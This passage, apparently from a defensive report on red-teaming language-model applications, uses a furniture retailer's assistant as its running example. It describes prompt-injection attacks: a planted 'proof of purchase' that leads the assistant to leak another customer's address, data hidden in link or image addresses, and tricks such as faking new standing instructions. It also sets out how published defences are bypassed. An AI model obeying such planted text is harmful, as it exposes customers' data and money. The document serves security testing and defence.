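| Attack budget | 50 attempts at each of 20 scenarios, with up to ten messages per attempt; testers could adapt after each failure |
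| Source of the attacks | 600 written for this assistant and 400 from a public collection; none discarded |
| Attempt | One fresh conversation |
| Success | Money leaves the test payment account |
| Results | 20 successes in 1,000 attempts, all in one of the 20 scenarios |
| Judge | The refund log; for abusive replies, a language model, with its sensitivity and specificity on a sample checked by hand |
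| Uncertainty | A 95% range for each rate, or an upper limit if nothing succeeded |
| Weaknesses | One cause, rated high |

The retailer should also get the full log of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often defined success rates ambiguously and omitted the calculation from their published code. Without detailed logs, it is usually impossible to recalculate a rate with a different definition of success or a better judge. The contract should require this log, because a supplier that recorded only the totals cannot produce it later.

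## Fixing what was found and testing again

Companies fix a much smaller share of the serious faults in language model applications than in other software. The most detailed figures come from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests and gave its records to the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, for analysis. The institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. The 2025 figures below are from Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities*.

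| | Tests of AI and language models | All tests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of findings that were high-risk, 2026 report | 32% | 12% |
| High-risk findings fixed, 2026 report | 38% | 86% at the typical organisation |
| High-risk findings fixed, 2025 report | 21% | 69% |

The two repair rates for 2026 are not quite comparable, because 86% describes a typical organisation and 38% seems to pool all the AI tests. The 2025 rates seem more comparable, and the gap between them is just as wide. The sample includes only Cobalt's paying customers, so it leaves out organisations that never test. Some customers may also have chosen to accept risks that Cobalt still counts as open.

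Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollman, mostly blames flaws inside the models, which security staff often cannot fix themselves (Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*). He recommends continuous penetration testing, which Cobalt sells. But he also recommends blocking the model's access to data, which customers can do without buying another test.

Repairs are often slow as well. The median organisation takes 39 days to resolve high-risk findings, though the target is often seven, according to Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026). The best performers fix half of their high-risk findings within 10 days, and the slowest tenth need 249. These times cover all kinds of software, with no separate figure for language models. In the accompanying survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners, 57% of top executives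 said their organisation consistently meets its repair deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners agreed, so directors should probably ask their engineers how repairs are going.

### Why one repair seldom closes the fault

Programmers can fully fix an SQL injection flaw, in which an attacker types database commands into a form, by sending their own command and the customer's text to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent fix, as David C explains, so blocking one wording of an attack leaves other wordings open.

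A fix can also stop working when another part of the system changes. The AI company may update the model behind the furniture retailer's assistant, perhaps without notice, and an attack sentence that the old model ignored may work on the new one. NHIMG's *What do security teams get wrong about LLM red teaming?*, a web page from a group that sells security courses, warns that a new connector or revised standing instructions can also bring back an old failure, but it gives no data on how often this happens.

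### One finding, seven possible fixes

Suppose the retailer's testers show that the planted "proof of purchase" works through the claims feature and its old shared account. The attack makes the assistant copy another customer's address into a status note that the attacker can read, and it succeeds in 12 of 40 fresh attempts.

The retailer has several possible fixes, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

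| Fix | Change to the claims feature | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the instructions | Tell the model to ignore orders in uploaded files | Other wordings, some of the time |
| Add a guardrail | Block status notes that contain a customer's address | An address spelled backwards |
| Retrain the model | The AI company trains it to resist planted text | New kinds of attack, and a long wait |
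| Remove data | The lookup tool stops returning addresses | Names and past orders |
| Cut permissions | The feature gets an account that reads only records with open claims | Other customers with open claims |
| Require approval | An employee confirms every status note | Whatever a tired employee misses |
| Check in ordinary code | The lookup tool refuses every record except that of the customer whose claim it is | Other routes to the database, and lies about the attacker's own order |

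Rewording the prompt is easy and helps a little. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) measured two such defences in a simulated marketplace, using attacks that tamper with the user's task. Marking which text is untrusted cut the attack success rate from 12.7% to 11.9%. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text cut it to 7.9%. Neither made the assistants less useful, so the retailer might as well do both, but they are not enough to close the finding.

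Purpura and colleagues describe guardrails as a common next step after red teaming, but attackers can adapt to them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study in which adaptive attacks bypassed all eight of the published defences it tested against indirect injection, with success rates above 50%. The twelve broken defences mentioned earlier are from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). A filter that checks whether a message is about furniture has a simpler weakness, because it makes one decision about the whole message. An attacker can exploit this by putting a question about sofas next to the attack.

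Retraining can make a model more resistant to attacks. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), retraining a small Llama model from Meta cut the attack success rate from 4.2% to 0.9%, and a second stage of training cut it to zero. However, these were the easiest tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests for agents, and the original model completed only a quarter of them while under attack. Some attacks may therefore have failed because the model was too weak to carry them out. The retailer normally can't retrain the AI company's model. If it retrains a copy, NIST suggests verifying that the retraining hasn't weakened the security controls.

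Removing data from what the model sees protects that data even when the model obeys the attacker. Summarising a claim doesn't require an address, so the lookup tool can leave it out. When a task does require an address, such as making a returns label, ordinary software can insert it without showing it to the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) tests a more general version of this idea. The agent writes its actions as code, and the programming language rejects any program that would reveal a value marked as secret. This blocked every attack, and the two models tested still gave correct answers in 99.2% and 90.0% of trials. However, the researchers designed both the tasks and the attacks themselves.

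Human approval is arguably weaker than its place in the table suggests. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Even a careful employee can miss an address hidden in invisible characters. The retailer could reserve approval for rare and expensive actions, such as refunds above $500, which an employee has time to check properly.

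The best fix for this finding is the check in ordinary code. The claims software tells the lookup tool which claim is open, and the tool rejects any call from the model for another customer's record. The check barely reduces usefulness, because no honest claim requires another customer's record. It also helps the retailer detect attacks. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. Each call the lookup tool rejects is a failed call that the retailer can investigate.

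### Designs that limit the damage

A check on one tool blocks one known route of attack. Researchers have also proposed designs for whole applications that should limit the damage from attacks nobody has thought of yet. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such designs, all based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

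In the simplest design, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer who asks about an order gets a link to it, and nothing written in the order can influence the model. But the assistant would refuse any reasonable request that needs an action the developers forgot to list.

In another design, the model writes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. A planted sentence then can't add a step, such as looking up a stranger, but it can still change the wording of the status note.

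A third suits the claims summary well. A separate copy of the model reads each claim, has no tools, and can return only a few fixed values, such as yes or no for whether the receipt is less than 30 days old. Ordinary software then assembles the list. A planted sentence can make the model misjudge the attacker's own claim, but a forged receipt could do that too.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who also use a furniture retailer's chatbot as an example, describe an attack that strict permissions do not stop. An attacker tricks a customer into pasting a malicious prompt into the chat. The chatbot then looks up that customer's details and hides them in a link or image address, which sends them to the attacker. The permission check passes because the customer is allowed to see those details. The retailer could block this route by having the chat window refuse links and images from other websites.

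#### What the designs cost

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give no measurements, but others have tested related designs. FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted. It keeps untrusted text away from the planning model, and a second model without tools reads that text when necessary. Before each action, ordinary code checks the labels and blocks the action if untrusted text has influenced it in a forbidden way. Progent restricts which tools an agent may call and how.

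| Design | Test | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the design | Tasks completed, without and with the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo, banking | 48 and 0 | 98.8% and 52.5% |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, office work | 33 and 0 | 75.0% and 59.0% |
| Progent | AgentDojo, Slack messages | 58% and 10.8% | 47.5% and 20.8%, under attack |
| Progent | Simulated marketplace | 12.7% and 13.6% | 96.1% and 88.4% |
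| DRIFT-iso, another system-level defence | Simulated marketplace | 12.7% and 6.4% | 96.1% and 99.4% |

The Slack results come from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), and the marketplace results from *Beyond Instruction Override*.

FIDES stopped every attack but lost almost half of the banking tasks. Many of those tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it, which the design forbids. A retailer's assistant should lose much less, because a customer's document should never determine whose record the assistant opens. A model that is better at reasoning also helps. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1.

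However, the perfect security score came from a test in which the researchers labelled data as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used that field. A real company does not know in advance which fields attackers will use. If the retailer labelled delivery notes as trusted, forgetting that customers write them, FIDES would let a planted sentence through.

Progent's results are mixed. In the Slack test, an attack adapted to the defence did no better than the standard one, but the researchers say their attack may have been weak. The defended agent also needed about 15 times as many calls to the model. In the marketplace, Progent did not help, possibly because those attacks misuse tools that the task needs. *INFUSE* (2026) found no clear reduction in attacks from Progent or from a second control of this kind, and Progent cut usefulness by 64 to 75% on three of the four models with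 usefulness figures. Among the defences added in that experiment, only a retrained model measurably improved security, which is the reverse of the order in the table of fixes. The researchers tested their own adaptations of the two controls, so the result doesn't rule out the approach, but the retailer shouldn't assume, without testing, that a general permission system will work.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) uses a harsher test, which assumes that the attacker already controls the model. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, and his authorisation checks outside the model had to catch it. In AgentDojo, data theft fell from 75–100% to zero, and manipulation fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. The share of tasks completed also fell, by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in two settings. Muruaga is an independent researcher who worked alone and tested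 his own design, so someone else should repeat the experiment.

His design also checks combinations of actions. An agent that may read confidential files and may send email can leak the files without breaking either permission, so the system records what the agent has done and blocks the email. It does not check the details of each call, so a refund for a three-month-old order would pass if the agent may issue refunds. The retailer would still need the date check in the refund tool.

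### Testing the repair

A regression test checks that an old fault has not come back. For the claims finding, the retailer should store the original document, several reworded versions and the exact conditions for success. It should also store a few honest claims, because a repair that blocks every claim would pass all the security tests.

The number of repeat tests needed depends on the fix. The original attack worked 30% of the time, so if the repair did nothing, nine independent attempts would have a 96% chance of including at least one success. If new instructions cut the rate to 3%, the testers would need about 100 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one. The check in ordinary code is much easier to test, because an engineer can bypass the model and request the wrong customer's record directly from the lookup tool. If the tool refuses, that one result is stronger evidence that the fix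 works than a hundred refusals from the assistant. The full attack is still worth running, in case the claims feature has another route to the database.

Someone other than the person who made the repair should do the retest. The engineer who fixed the lookup tool will naturally test the route they had in mind, and may not know that a feature for delivery reminders uses the same old account. The retester should first repeat the attack from the report, then spend an hour or two trying to get around the repair. If the engineer sees all the reworded attacks, they might write a fix that blocks only those, so it helps to withhold some.

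### When to test again

NIST suggests reassessing a model's risks after retraining it or connecting it to a document search, and whenever an organisation uses another company's model for a purpose that the first tests did not cover. The retailer can turn this into a short list of events that call for a reassessment.

| Change | Example | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | The AI company replaces the model | All stored attacks, plus at least a day of new ones |
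| New tool or permission | The assistant can change delivery addresses | The new tool, alone and in combination with the old ones |
| New data source | The search function includes product reviews | Planted text in the new source |
| New instructions | The marketing team asks for a friendlier tone | All stored attacks |

Adding product reviews to the documents a model searches is an easy change to overlook. In their furniture retailer example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues rate the risk of planted text in the retailer's documents as low because employees write them, and they explicitly assume that the search excludes reviews. Including reviews would let any customer write text that the model reads, even if the model and its tools stayed the same.

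The retailer can't schedule a test for a change it doesn't know about. It should ask the AI company for a version of the model that won't change and for notice before that version is retired, and it should record which version answers each request. It can also run a small set of stored attacks every night. If an attack that failed for three months works, something has changed, even if no one announced it.

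### Accepting the risk that remains

Some faults will not be fixed. NIST lists four responses to a high-priority risk: reduce it, transfer it (for example through insurance), avoid it by dropping the feature, or accept it. It suggests reducing, transferring or avoiding any risk above the organisation's tolerance, which leaves acceptance for risks within that tolerance. The retailer therefore needs to decide how much risk it tolerates before anyone is asked to sign off on an unfixed fault.

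After the repair, a customer can still plant a sentence that makes the assistant describe a bad claim as a good one. The retailer might reasonably accept this if an employee checks the receipt before paying. The written record should state:

- the fault, and the worst that an attacker could do with it
- why the retailer is not fixing it, with an estimate of the yearly loss
- any temporary limit, such as a cap on refunds
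- who accepts the risk, and on what date the acceptance expires.

The person who signs the acceptance should be responsible for the loss, so the head of customer accounts is a better choice than the manager of the launch. An acceptance should lapse after any change listed in the table above. If the retailer later lets the assistant pay small claims automatically, nobody checks the receipt any more, and the reason for accepting the risk no longer holds. A customer's lawyers may also read the record, so it should give the real reason.

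In action MS-2.7-006, NIST suggests that organisations measure the rate at which they carry out recommendations from security checks and incidents. A single percentage can mislead, because if the testers report three serious findings and seven minor ones, the retailer can reach a repair rate of 70% without fixing any of the serious ones. It should calculate the rate separately for each level of severity, record how many days each repair took, and count a finding as fixed only after it passes the retest. It should also record accepted risks separately, because otherwise it could raise the repair rate by accepting risks instead of fixing them.

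## What the evidence shows about the benefits

Testing, repairing and retesting all cost money, so the furniture retailer needs to know what it gets in return. Advocates claim several benefits for red teaming, some much easier to prove than others. Anyone can show that a red team finds faults by pointing to a fault it found, but proving that a test prevented an attack requires knowing what would have happened without the test.

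### Red teaming finds real faults

Strong evidence shows that red teams find real faults. The most striking example is the competition mentioned earlier, in which attackers broke all 22 models. Its organisers, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, describe it in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

For a month in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking AI agents in 44 simulated workplaces, without knowing which model they were facing. An automated judge ruled on each attempt, and participants could appeal to human experts. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 (3.4%) got an agent to break its rules. Every model failed repeatedly, whatever the attackers were trying to make it do.

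The organisers also calculated success rates per user session, which are higher because a session can contain many attempts:

| What the attacker wanted | Attack typed into the chat | Attack planted in other material |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| A forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| A goal that conflicts with the agent's rules | 7.0% | No figure |
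| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Planted attacks worked far better than typed ones, especially at triggering forbidden actions. The retailer is therefore right to worry more about uploaded documents than about what customers type.

If every model fails a test, the retailer can't use the result to determine which model is safe. The attack success rates are slightly more informative, and Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest. But the models date from early 2025, so the ranking is of little use to anyone choosing one now.

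The failures are more informative about how to design an application. In one scenario, a medical clerk agent had access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to obtain somebody else's. The agent's instructions prohibited it from looking up anyone except the current user, but the lookup tool returned other patients' records when the agent looked them up. The retailer has almost the same problem. The competition shows that a determined attacker can eventually get past a rule that exists only in a model's instructions. The clerk's tool apparently had no check in ordinary code, so the competition does not show whether attackers could get past one.

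Changing to another company's model would not have solved the problem, because many attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. A single template, with the harmful request swapped in, made one Google model break the rules in 58% of the scenarios and one Meta model in 33%. Larger models were not reliably safer either. Some of the most common tricks were simple, such as faking new standing instructions or pretending a new session had begun.

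Not every attack transfers, though. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a later competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. About 3.2% succeeded. The organisers published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but on none of the closed models, whose developers keep the model files private.

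The retailer can learn all of this for free, so a paid test should look for faults specific to the retailer's assistant, such as the old shared account.

Some evidence also suggests that red teams find problems other tests miss. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined five published exercises on individual models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. In all six, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. However, the cases came from public reports and news stories, and companies are less likely to publicise exercises that find nothing.

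None of these studies estimates what share of the faults a red team finds, which the retailer would need for the formula in the earlier worked example. The retailer could estimate this share by leaving four known faults in the test copy without telling the testers. If they found only one, the retailer would have little reason to trust them when they report no faults elsewhere. The estimate would be rough, because four is a small sample and planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, but it would be better than guessing.

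### Automated attackers solve more puzzles

The main evidence that automation finds more comes from *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work for Dreadnode, whose free website, Crucible, has puzzles in which users attack language models, typically by making a chatbot reveal a hidden string of characters. The study covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 puzzles over 400 days.

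The researchers found that users eventually solved 69.5% of the puzzles on which they automated at least some of their attempts, and 47.6% of those they worked on entirely by hand. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded. The 69.5% figure is based on only 347 cases, each a single user working on a single puzzle.

Users chose their own puzzles, so the automated group might have done better by choosing easier ones. Mulla and colleagues suspect instead that automation was more common on hard puzzles, because a person who can solve a puzzle by hand in five minutes has no reason to write a program for it.

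Their results for each puzzle show that the choice of puzzles does not explain the difference in success rates between manual and automated users. If the manual users had tried the puzzles in the same proportions as the automated users, but kept their own success rate on each one, they would have solved about 48%, almost the same as their actual rate. Two puzzles that no one solved by hand account for some of the remaining gap, but leaving them out still gives about 54% for manual users and 71% for automated ones.

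Effort is a better explanation, since automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions averaged 8. In one puzzle, a chatbot had to keep a database table called "concessions" secret, and an automated attacker got the contents on attempt 614 by asking about "confessions" instead. Few people would have continued that long by hand. But people could also succeed quickly with a good idea. One user got a secret string in 12 attempts by asking the chatbot to write the answer to a riddle.

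Skill may matter too, because people who can write an attack program probably know more about security than the average visitor to the site. The study did not randomly assign users to a method, so its results do not separate the benefit of automation from the skill of the people who use it.

Another weakness is how the researchers identified automated sessions. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual, so someone who gave up after two tries would probably count as a manual failure. For less obvious sessions, they used a trained classifier and two language models, and counted a session as automated if either language model flagged it. They acknowledge that this probably mislabelled some manual sessions. The counts are also odd, because one language model flagged 881 sessions, yet the combined total is 868.

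Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automated persistence. This is sensible, but their own figures do not directly support it. Users who relied only on automation solved 76.9% of their puzzles, while those who combined it with manual attempts solved 63.1%. This may be because people often turn to a program after failing by hand, which would give the combined group a larger share of difficult puzzles.

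The retailer can conclude that many attempts find weaknesses that a few attempts miss, and that using a program is the cheapest way to make many attempts. It should be more careful about applying the exact percentages, because every puzzle has a definite answer and the site immediately confirms when a user has found it. Only some of the retailer's goals share these features.

### Do test results predict what happens in use?

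Red-team results would be more valuable if they predicted how an application behaves once ordinary people use it. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes NIST's pilot for the programme of the same name. The pilot compared red-team results directly with behaviour in ordinary use. Five organisations submitted seven applications for planning trips, planning meals or discussing television series without spoilers.

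The pilot tested applications in three ways. In model testing, the application received a fixed script of three to eight prompts. In red teaming, people tried to break the application's rules, for example by getting it to reveal how a series ends. NIST chose spoilers as a harmless substitute for private or dangerous information. In field testing, people used the application normally to find information or make plans. Specialists then annotated the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires.

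NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, from 0 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest risk). The overall scores combine many questions, including whether answers were helpful and up to date. The guardrail scores cover only whether the application released or withheld something it should not have.

| Score | Type of test | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Fixed script | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
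| Overall | Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Overall | Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Guardrails | Fixed script | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| Guardrails | Red teaming | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| Guardrails | Field testing | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |

NIST warns against comparing the three applications, because each had a different task. But comparing the types of test for a single application is reasonable.

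Red teaming came much closer than the fixed script to the overall scores from field testing. It differed from them by 0.5 to 0.7 points, while the script differed by 1.6 to 3.5. The script made the trip planner look almost perfect and the meal planner look terrible, but field testers found neither to be true. A script of a few prompts is a weak baseline, though, and a longer one might have done better.

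Red teaming's advantage over the script largely disappears on guardrails, the part of the score that matters most for security. The script's guardrail score was closer to the field testing score for the trip planner and the TV guide, and red teaming's was closer only for the meal planner. Red teaming gave a higher guardrail score than field testing for all three, which is unsurprising because the red teamers were trying to break the rules.

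These comparisons are also based on very little data. The scores in *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) used feedback from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, and annotations of 196 sessions. The scores do not yet account for uncertainty, so Greenberg and colleagues advise against using them to rank models. They also point out that the meal planner's high script score came from a small sample. Across the pilot, annotators answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules.

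The pilot's field tests also included no attackers. *Reality Check* (2025) describes field testing as a way to learn what happens under regular use, including rare situations that laboratory tests might miss, but regular use does not include a dishonest customer with a planted document. ARIA therefore offers modest evidence that red teaming can predict ordinary users' experience and no evidence that it can predict attacks, which is what a security buyer most wants to know.

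The retailer could collect its own evidence by listing the routes its testers used and, after a year, comparing them with the lookup tool's rejected calls and any confirmed attacks. If most of the suspicious calls came by a route the testers hadn't tried, the retailer should give the next team different goals or hire a different team.

### Fewer attacks, at a lower price

Good results may not last, because published defences have often failed against attackers who adapt. Even lasting results would not show that red teaming reduces the number of successful attacks on real customers, which is what the retailer is paying for.

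None of the studies above measured this benefit. The competition used simulated tools, Crucible sets puzzles, and ARIA's field testers were ordinary users. HackerOne comes closer by linking wider testing to fewer reported attacks, but this is only a correlation.

Comparing a company's incidents before and after it starts red teaming would not establish whether red teaming improves security, because attackers' habits change from year to year. A company that has just read an alarming report from its red team may also watch its logs more closely and discover attacks it would previously have missed. Its reported incidents could then rise even if its security had improved.

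A randomised trial would avoid these problems, but it might have to be very large. Researchers would randomly choose half of a group of companies to receive a red team exercise, and count successful attacks in both halves. The number of companies needed in each half is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the yearly chance of a successful attack without the exercise, and p₂ is the yearly chance with it. The constants give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

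In the earlier worked example, an untested retailer had a 6% chance of a successful attack in a year. The weaker exercise, after which the retailer fixed only half of the faults found, cut this to 4.5%, and the better exercise cut it to 0.6%. A trial would need about 3,500 companies in each group to detect the weaker exercise's effect, but only about 170 in each to detect the better one's. If red teaming worked as well as its strongest advocates suggest, a trial with a few hundred companies could show it.

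A large company could run a smaller version. If it had 40 assistants waiting for their first test, it could test them in random order and compare those already tested with those still waiting. With so few assistants, there would probably be too few successful attacks to measure reliably, but the company could count something more frequent, such as suspicious tool calls that got through.

#### What penetration tests and bounties can add

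Penetration tests and bug bounties are a possible source of evidence because organisations have used them for much longer than they have red teamed language models. Cobalt's records show how many serious faults testers found and how many of them customers fixed, but not how many attacks the fixes prevented.

The evidence from penetration testing applies best to ordinary software faults. If a tester finds an old shared account and an engineer closes it, the benefit is the same whether the tester calls the work a penetration test or red teaming. The evidence applies poorly to weaknesses in the model itself, which are harder to fix permanently. Customers also leave a larger share of serious faults unfixed in AI systems than in other software.

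The 2025 competition was in effect a large bounty programme, so its prize money gives a rough idea of the cost of finding faults this way. The prizes came to less than $3 per successful attack. Many of the attacks were probably variations on one another, so a fairer measure is the cost of breaking one model in one scenario, which was about $180 across 22 models and 44 scenarios.

This low price per successful attack covers only the prizes. The organisers also had to build the scenarios, run the models and settle the appeals. The participants supplied most of the labour over a month, for an average of about $86 each. People might do that for a famous competition with AI companies watching, but probably not for a furniture retailer. The price also can't be used to estimate the cost of preventing an attack, since the organisers didn't have to repair anything.

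To show that red teaming is better value than other controls, a study would have to compare what each costs and how far each reduces losses on similar systems. Often even the costs are not available. None of the six exercises in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* came with a complete account of its cost. Companies usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers, but not what they paid experts or spent on computing. Two of the exercises reportedly involved six or seven months of testing before a release, so they probably cost far more than the retailer's fortnight of testing.

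### The critics and the replies

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Michael Feffer and colleagues call it "security theater" to treat the kind of red teaming defined in public documents as a cure for every risk. The term means measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They still recommend using red teaming alongside other evaluations, and accept that companies may do effective work in private.

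The main complaint about the six red teaming exercises is that outsiders cannot tell whether they changed anything. All six found problems, but none led the developer to decide against releasing the model. The companies often gave no details of their repairs, and no common standard existed for reporting improvements, so it was hard to know whether they had dealt with the problems adequately.

The researchers also surveyed 104 papers on red teaming and related attacks. Of these, 69 studied only risks that people can reasonably disagree about, such as whether a reply is offensive. Only 19 focused on risks that nobody would accept, such as leaked private information, and another 14 covered both. Most of this research therefore did not address the kind of risk that would worry a retailer storing customers' addresses.

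Defenders of red teaming can fairly answer that a developer doesn't need to cancel a release if it can fix the problem first. All six exercises also date from 2023 or earlier, when the practice was new, and NVIDIA now says it postpones releases after poor results. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft acknowledge the "healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts work. A company could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many serious faults its testers found, how many it fixed, and how many attacks still worked on the retest. It could do this without revealing the attacks.

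*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* cites a survey in which 98% of the experts surveyed agreed that laboratories developing artificial general intelligence should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. This is weaker evidence of a benefit because it shows that experts think the practice is wise, not that it prevents harm.

In February 2025, Fortune reported a more basic objection from Sven Cattell, who leads the AI Village at DEF CON. He argued that the public cannot properly red team an AI model when the documentation of its intended behaviour is fragmented and inadequate. Without clear documentation, testers and developers can argue indefinitely about whether something is a flaw.

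The objection is serious for a general-purpose model, which people use for everything from homework to legal advice. It is less of a problem for the retailer, which can write down that the assistant must never pay a refund after 30 days. If the retailer can't yet state its rules that clearly, it should work them out before paying a red team to test them.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object that current work concentrates on flaws in models and neglects the people, organisations and software around them. They want red teams to question a system at every stage, from the first idea through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. At the first stage, a team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. If the retailer's team had asked why the assistant needed to pay refunds when it could pass each request to an employee, they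 could have avoided the refund problem before anyone wrote the tool.

Current practice is sometimes broader than Majumdar and colleagues suggest. Models made up only about a quarter of the products that Microsoft's red team described testing, and the most useful findings in the retailer's example concern permissions and tools. Widening the term "red teaming" to include planning meetings would make it even harder for buyers to know what they are paying for. Much of what Majumdar and colleagues recommend for the early stages is close to threat modelling and design review, which the retailer can do under those names.

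Their point about repairs is harder to dispute. They argue that red teaming is performative unless the organisation tracks the findings, fixes the important ones and checks that the fixes do not cause new problems. By that standard, the retailer's weaker exercise was partly performative, however skilled the testers were, because half of the faults they found remained unfixed.

Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, respond to a different criticism, that in-house teams look mainly for harms their company has already thought of. They propose public exercises run with government bodies. They helped organise the red teaming in NIST's pilot, which was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. Some of the highest scorers then tested office software from four companies at a security conference.

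Kennedy and colleagues say red-teaming events could help smaller companies that cannot afford a good test of their own. The retailer might benefit from one, especially if it found misunderstandings that its own staff would never think of. But the proposal comes from people who organise these events, and a wider range of testers does not by itself show that the tests prevent attacks.

### How strong the evidence is

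| Claim | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming finds real faults | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*: attackers broke all 22 models | Strong, although the tools were simulated |
| It finds faults that other tests miss | *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*: it did so in all six exercises | Moderate; the cases came from public reports |
| Automation finds more | Mulla and colleagues: users solved 69.5% of puzzles with automation and 47.6% by hand | Moderate; effort and skill may explain the gap |
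| Results predict ordinary use | NIST: red teaming was closer than a fixed script on overall scores, but not consistently on guardrails | Weak; three applications and few testers |
| A good result lasts | Published defences have often failed against attackers who adapt | The evidence points the other way |
| Red teaming reduces successful attacks | HackerOne's survey: organisations that tested more widely were less likely to report attacks | Weak; careful organisations may differ in other ways |
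| It does so more cheaply than other controls | The competition's prize money gives a cost for finding faults, but not for preventing attacks | Not shown by any of these studies |
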